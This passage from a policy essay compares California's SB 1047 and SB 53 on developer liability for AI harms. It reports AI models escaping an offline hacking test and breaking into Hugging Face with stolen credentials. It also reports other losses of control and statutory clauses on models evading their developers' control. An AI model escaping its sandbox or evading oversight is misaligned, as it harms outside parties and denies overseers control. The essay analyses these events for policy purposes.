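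Calvin called this a narrow set of cases because the model would have to cost more than $100 million to train, show a catastrophic ability in tests, and have no safeguard that would survive its release. He thought Meta's largest model at the time had cost well under $100 million, and he expected the best open models below the threshold to improve every year. Lofgren was therefore wrong to suggest that developers would stop releasing open models. But for the few models that met all of Calvin's conditions, the bill would have come close to banning open release. Weil said so more plainly than the sponsors did, and thought the danger justified it.

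Some opponents would have rejected even that. Calvin gave the example of Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher he respected. As Calvin described Howard's view, a model's weights are a long list of numbers, and the government should never stop anyone from publishing a list of numbers. Calvin replied that you could just as well call plutonium a combination of molecules. Howard accepted that the risks might be real, so no safety test could settle this disagreement.

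### The case that the bill was too weak

Lofgren thought the science was too immature for this kind of liability. Weil saw that immaturity as a reason to prefer strict liability. He argued that the state would find it extremely hard to prove that a developer's safeguards were inadequate when no one had yet thought of better ones, while strict liability would give developers a reason to invent them.

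Suppose a payments agent has a 2% chance of causing the $600 million theft even after its developer has taken every known precaution, so the expected loss is $12 million. The developer could halve that risk by spending $4 million on research. Under a negligence rule, it has little financial reason to do so, because it would owe nothing if the theft happened. Under strict liability, the research would reduce its expected liability by $6 million.

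Weil answered the charge that this would stifle innovation by arguing that developers would pay only for the harm they caused, so a model that did more good than harm should still be profitable. That does not necessarily follow, because a developer does not collect all the good its model does. If a medical model saves thousands of lives, most of the benefit goes to the patients, and a company that had to pay for every harm might not release it.

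Weil was more persuasive about very large disasters. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. He proposed compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. He also wanted punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on how much worse they could have been. SB 1047 required no insurance and kept the ordinary rule for punitive damages.

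Calvin's argument from uncertainty supports strict liability at least as well as it supports the bill. Under strict liability, a developer would still owe nothing if no harm occurred, and courts would not have to judge its tests, which would remove much of Lofgren's objection. But strict liability would have made the dispute over open-weight models worse, and probably the politics too. Wiener told Piper that his bill was light-touch partly because it rejected strict liability.

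### What happened by 2026

Wiener wrote in May 2024 that existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities the bill addressed. Calvin agreed in August that they were "not incredibly dangerous", but thought the next generation, which he expected in 2025, might be different. Gandhi was more worried, writing that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. On hacking, though, Gandhi cited a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities".

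In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's technical report called their actions "unintended" and said the models had been trying to solve the tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malice on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

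On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early signs that one of its upcoming models, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. On September 20, another of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

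Without being asked, AI models have now done something to an outside company that would probably be a crime if a person did it. Lofgren's word "hypothetical" no longer fits that part of the bill. Still, there is no sign that the Hugging Face attack killed anyone or caused anything close to $500 million of damage, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the September model. A model that can steal credentials and find new software flaws has some of the skills needed for a far larger crime, but these incidents do not show that it could complete one before somebody stopped it.

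They also reveal a gap in the bill. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, but many of SB 1047's duties, including the ban on unreasonably risky models, applied only to release or to uses beyond training and testing. OpenAI would still have needed a safety protocol, security measures and a way to shut the models down, and the Attorney General would have had to show a failure in one of those. Calvin had told companies they were "good" if they tested a model, found no danger and released it without harm, which assumed that the testing itself was safe.

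On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials had told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that damaged property could have cost the developer of a $100 million model up to $10 million, which equals the penalty for 4,000 violations at Bonta's rate.

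*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report gives him some support, since the company's agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. Whatever the court decides, the next developer whose model breaks out of a test will find it much harder to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. Weil had good reason to worry about proving fault in 2024, but each incident like this makes the problem a little less serious.

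## Why Wiener later passed a law without liability

Governor Newsom did not list liability among his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered models based on the computing power and money spent on them. He thought a smaller, specialized model might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used the system in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

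Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." He also allowed that the state might have to act without Congress. He does not discuss damages or lawsuits in his veto message. Making developers pay for catastrophes would be one severe consequence, and if small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to make more developers liable. Nothing Newsom wrote rejects liability as such, though he may have had objections that he left out.

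In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed this advice while he could still amend the bill. He also said the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This is hard to reconcile with his argument in the spring and summer that California's negligence law already bound them.

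The sponsors did not mention liability in their statements either. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Olle blamed the technology industry's money and influence. Gandhi came closest, warning that young people would inherit a world "bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way."

### How SB 53 took shape

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier AI under three academic and policy leaders. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. In January 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53 with the two parts of the old bill he considered least controversial, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He then waited for the group's report.

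The final report, released in June, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, from that September, the group mostly recommended the policies Newsom had just vetoed but did not seriously discuss legal liability. On July 9 Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports to his bill, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. One of his social media posts about the changes ended with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

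Transformer reported that legislators later removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits, which would have begun only in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), where Calvin now worked, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced SB 1047's third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 does "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems."

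The enacted text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

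### The autonomous-conduct clause in its new form

SB 53 still covers an AI model that does something by itself that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The provision's wording and effect differ from those of the clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "Limited" | None that is "meaningful" |
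| Conduct | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in one incident |
| Developer's duty | Reasonable care to prevent the harm | A published plan for managing the risk, which the developer must follow |
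| Money the state can seek | Damages, plus a penalty tied to the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation |

The new clause is narrower than SB 1047's in most respects. An agent whose owner checks on it once a day has limited oversight, but a developer could argue that this oversight is still meaningful. Arson is no longer listed, so a fire counts only if it also amounts to another listed crime. The hypothetical payments agent that steals $600 million would fall below the new threshold. But an autonomous cyberattack now counts whatever its target, while SB 1047's separate cyberattack category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

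Autonomy also has a larger place in SB 53 than it had in SB 1047. SB 53 lists three ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, which are giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. The last two concern AI acting by itself. Wiener had played down such risks in 2024, and they became more prominent once the legislation no longer made developers liable for them.

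SB 53 requires a developer's plan to address these risks, but it does not require the developer to take reasonable care to prevent them. A developer that follows a weak plan and reports truthfully can release a dangerous model and owe nothing under the statute when the model does serious harm.

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in one way, by requiring a company's plans to cover internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. This partly closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed in the older bill.

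Wiener's office gave "loss of model control" as an example of an incident companies would have to report, but under the enacted law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, might therefore not qualify.

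### Wiener's explanation and other people's

Wiener briefly explained the change in a TechCrunch interview while SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision (Zeff, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, 2025). He said it was no surprise that the large AI companies were fighting him less over SB 53, because SB 1047 had been "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 was "more of a transparency bill". He credited the governor with the new direction, saying "The governor laid out a path, and we followed that path".

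Wiener was blunter that October, when he spoke with two law scholars on a podcast episode, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that under SB 1047, a company that skipped its safety testing could have been held liable if something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 was a transparency law. He also called the 2024 fight "exceptionally painful" and said it had lost him supporters.

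Wiener did not call liability a mistake in either interview. He presented the new bill, SB 53, as a response to SB 1047's defeat and to the working group's advice. But Newsom had not asked him in the veto message to drop liability, the working group had said little about it, and both houses of the Legislature had passed SB 1047 by wide margins. Wiener seems to have judged for himself what Newsom would sign, and SB 53 became law.

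The lack of liability, lighter duties and less vocal industry opposition are more likely reasons for Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 than his stated objections to SB 1047. He had criticized SB 1047 for relying on computing power, yet SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It does even less about small, dangerous models than SB 1047 would have, and the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models might require another law.

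Journalists have put this more harshly than Wiener. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law "was weakened after tech industry lobbying" and had traded away its liability provisions. Transformer called the bill "watered-down" and thought it was designed to avoid alarming industry critics.

Wiener seems to have made concessions to get the law signed, and a change of mind is the least likely explanation. In his 2023 outline, he promised "strong liability" for developers who failed to take precautions, according to a California State Senate press release. His 2026 campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, still lists SB 1047 in his legislative record and describes it as requiring developers to accept liability for harms their systems caused. He also predicted that the audits might return under California's next governor, according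 to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

### Whether disclosure can do the work of liability

Transformer suggested that SB 53 might indirectly strengthen future lawsuits, because published safety policies would help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. For example, four of the five largest developers might promise in their plans to test every payments agent for unauthorized transfers. If the fifth does not, and its agent empties somebody's account, the victim can show a jury what its competitors do. The victim's case is even stronger if the company promised the test and then skipped it. SB 53 gives victims many of the same documents that SB 1047 would have, but it doesn't direct courts to compare developers' safety protocols, as SB 1047 would have done.

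SB 53 leaves room for such suits by preserving every right and remedy under existing law. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature also declares that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Those findings do not create a duty, but a victim's lawyer would certainly cite them.

Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own plan, its lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible. If every company promises little, comparing a defendant with its competitors starts to help the defendant, although courts can find a whole industry careless. Wiener was counting on embarrassment to prevent this. He told Frazier and colleagues that a developer could admit to having no safety policy, but that few would because of the public reaction. The enacted text is stricter than he suggested because it requires every large developer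 to write a plan, but it lets the company decide most of what the plan says.

Outsiders will also struggle to learn whether companies follow their plans. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized summaries. With the audits gone, Transformer wrote, enforcement would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects them even when the danger they report breaks no law, which Wiener considered an important advance. But the new protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

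Even perfect disclosure would not compensate victims. If the developer of the payments agent broke its own plan, the Attorney General could seek $1 million for each violation, but the robbed firms would get nothing under SB 53 toward their $600 million loss. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought damages as well. The firms can still sue for negligence, and AB 316 stops the developer from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. A published plan may prove that the developer was careless, but the economic loss rule could defeat the firms' claim anyway.

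The penalty is also a weak deterrent by itself. For a company with just over $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. A developer could easily save more by skipping an expensive test. SB 53 can help victims win a negligence suit they could already bring, but where they have no such suit, the developer has little to fear except bad publicity.

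### What Wiener wants from Congress

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in November 2026. He will enter Congress as a freshman in a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI, according to *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026). In his campaign platform, he declared that "transparency is not enough" and called for a federal regulator, minimum safety standards, independent checks, steep fines, and court power to halt development at companies that repeatedly and willfully broke the standards. These measures would restore much of what SB 53 left out, but the platform includes no proposal that developers pay damages for catastrophes.

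Hours after his victory, Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a strong federal regulator, required testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a mandatory "kill switch" to shut models down. He opposed any broad federal override of state AI laws, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Opponents criticized him because his campaign had received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group with substantial funding from Anthropic. He replied that the group had backed him because he was the first American lawmaker to write and pass AI regulation.

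Wiener went further at an Axios event on December 3. Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that Wiener wanted to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, until strong safeguards exist, if they ever do. He also proposed capping the computing power used for AI research, development and training. Neither account lists liability among his proposals.

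In 2024 Calvin recommended liability partly because it would cost developers much less than a halt if the risks turned out not to be real. A cap on computing power would cost them a great deal whether or not the risks were real. Wiener now says that "we are running out of time" and that Congress cannot take a year or two to work out what to do. That may be why he no longer talks about liability, since a lawsuit comes after a disaster and he is trying to prevent one he thinks could be close.

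Wiener's opposition to a federal override still matters to anyone who wants to sue an AI developer. Depending on its wording, a broad override could invalidate AB 316 and perhaps bar some ordinary negligence claims. If Congress instead set minimum safety standards and still allowed state lawsuits, victims could cite a breach of those standards as evidence of carelessness. The standards would be a firmer measure of reasonable care than a plan the developer wrote for itself.
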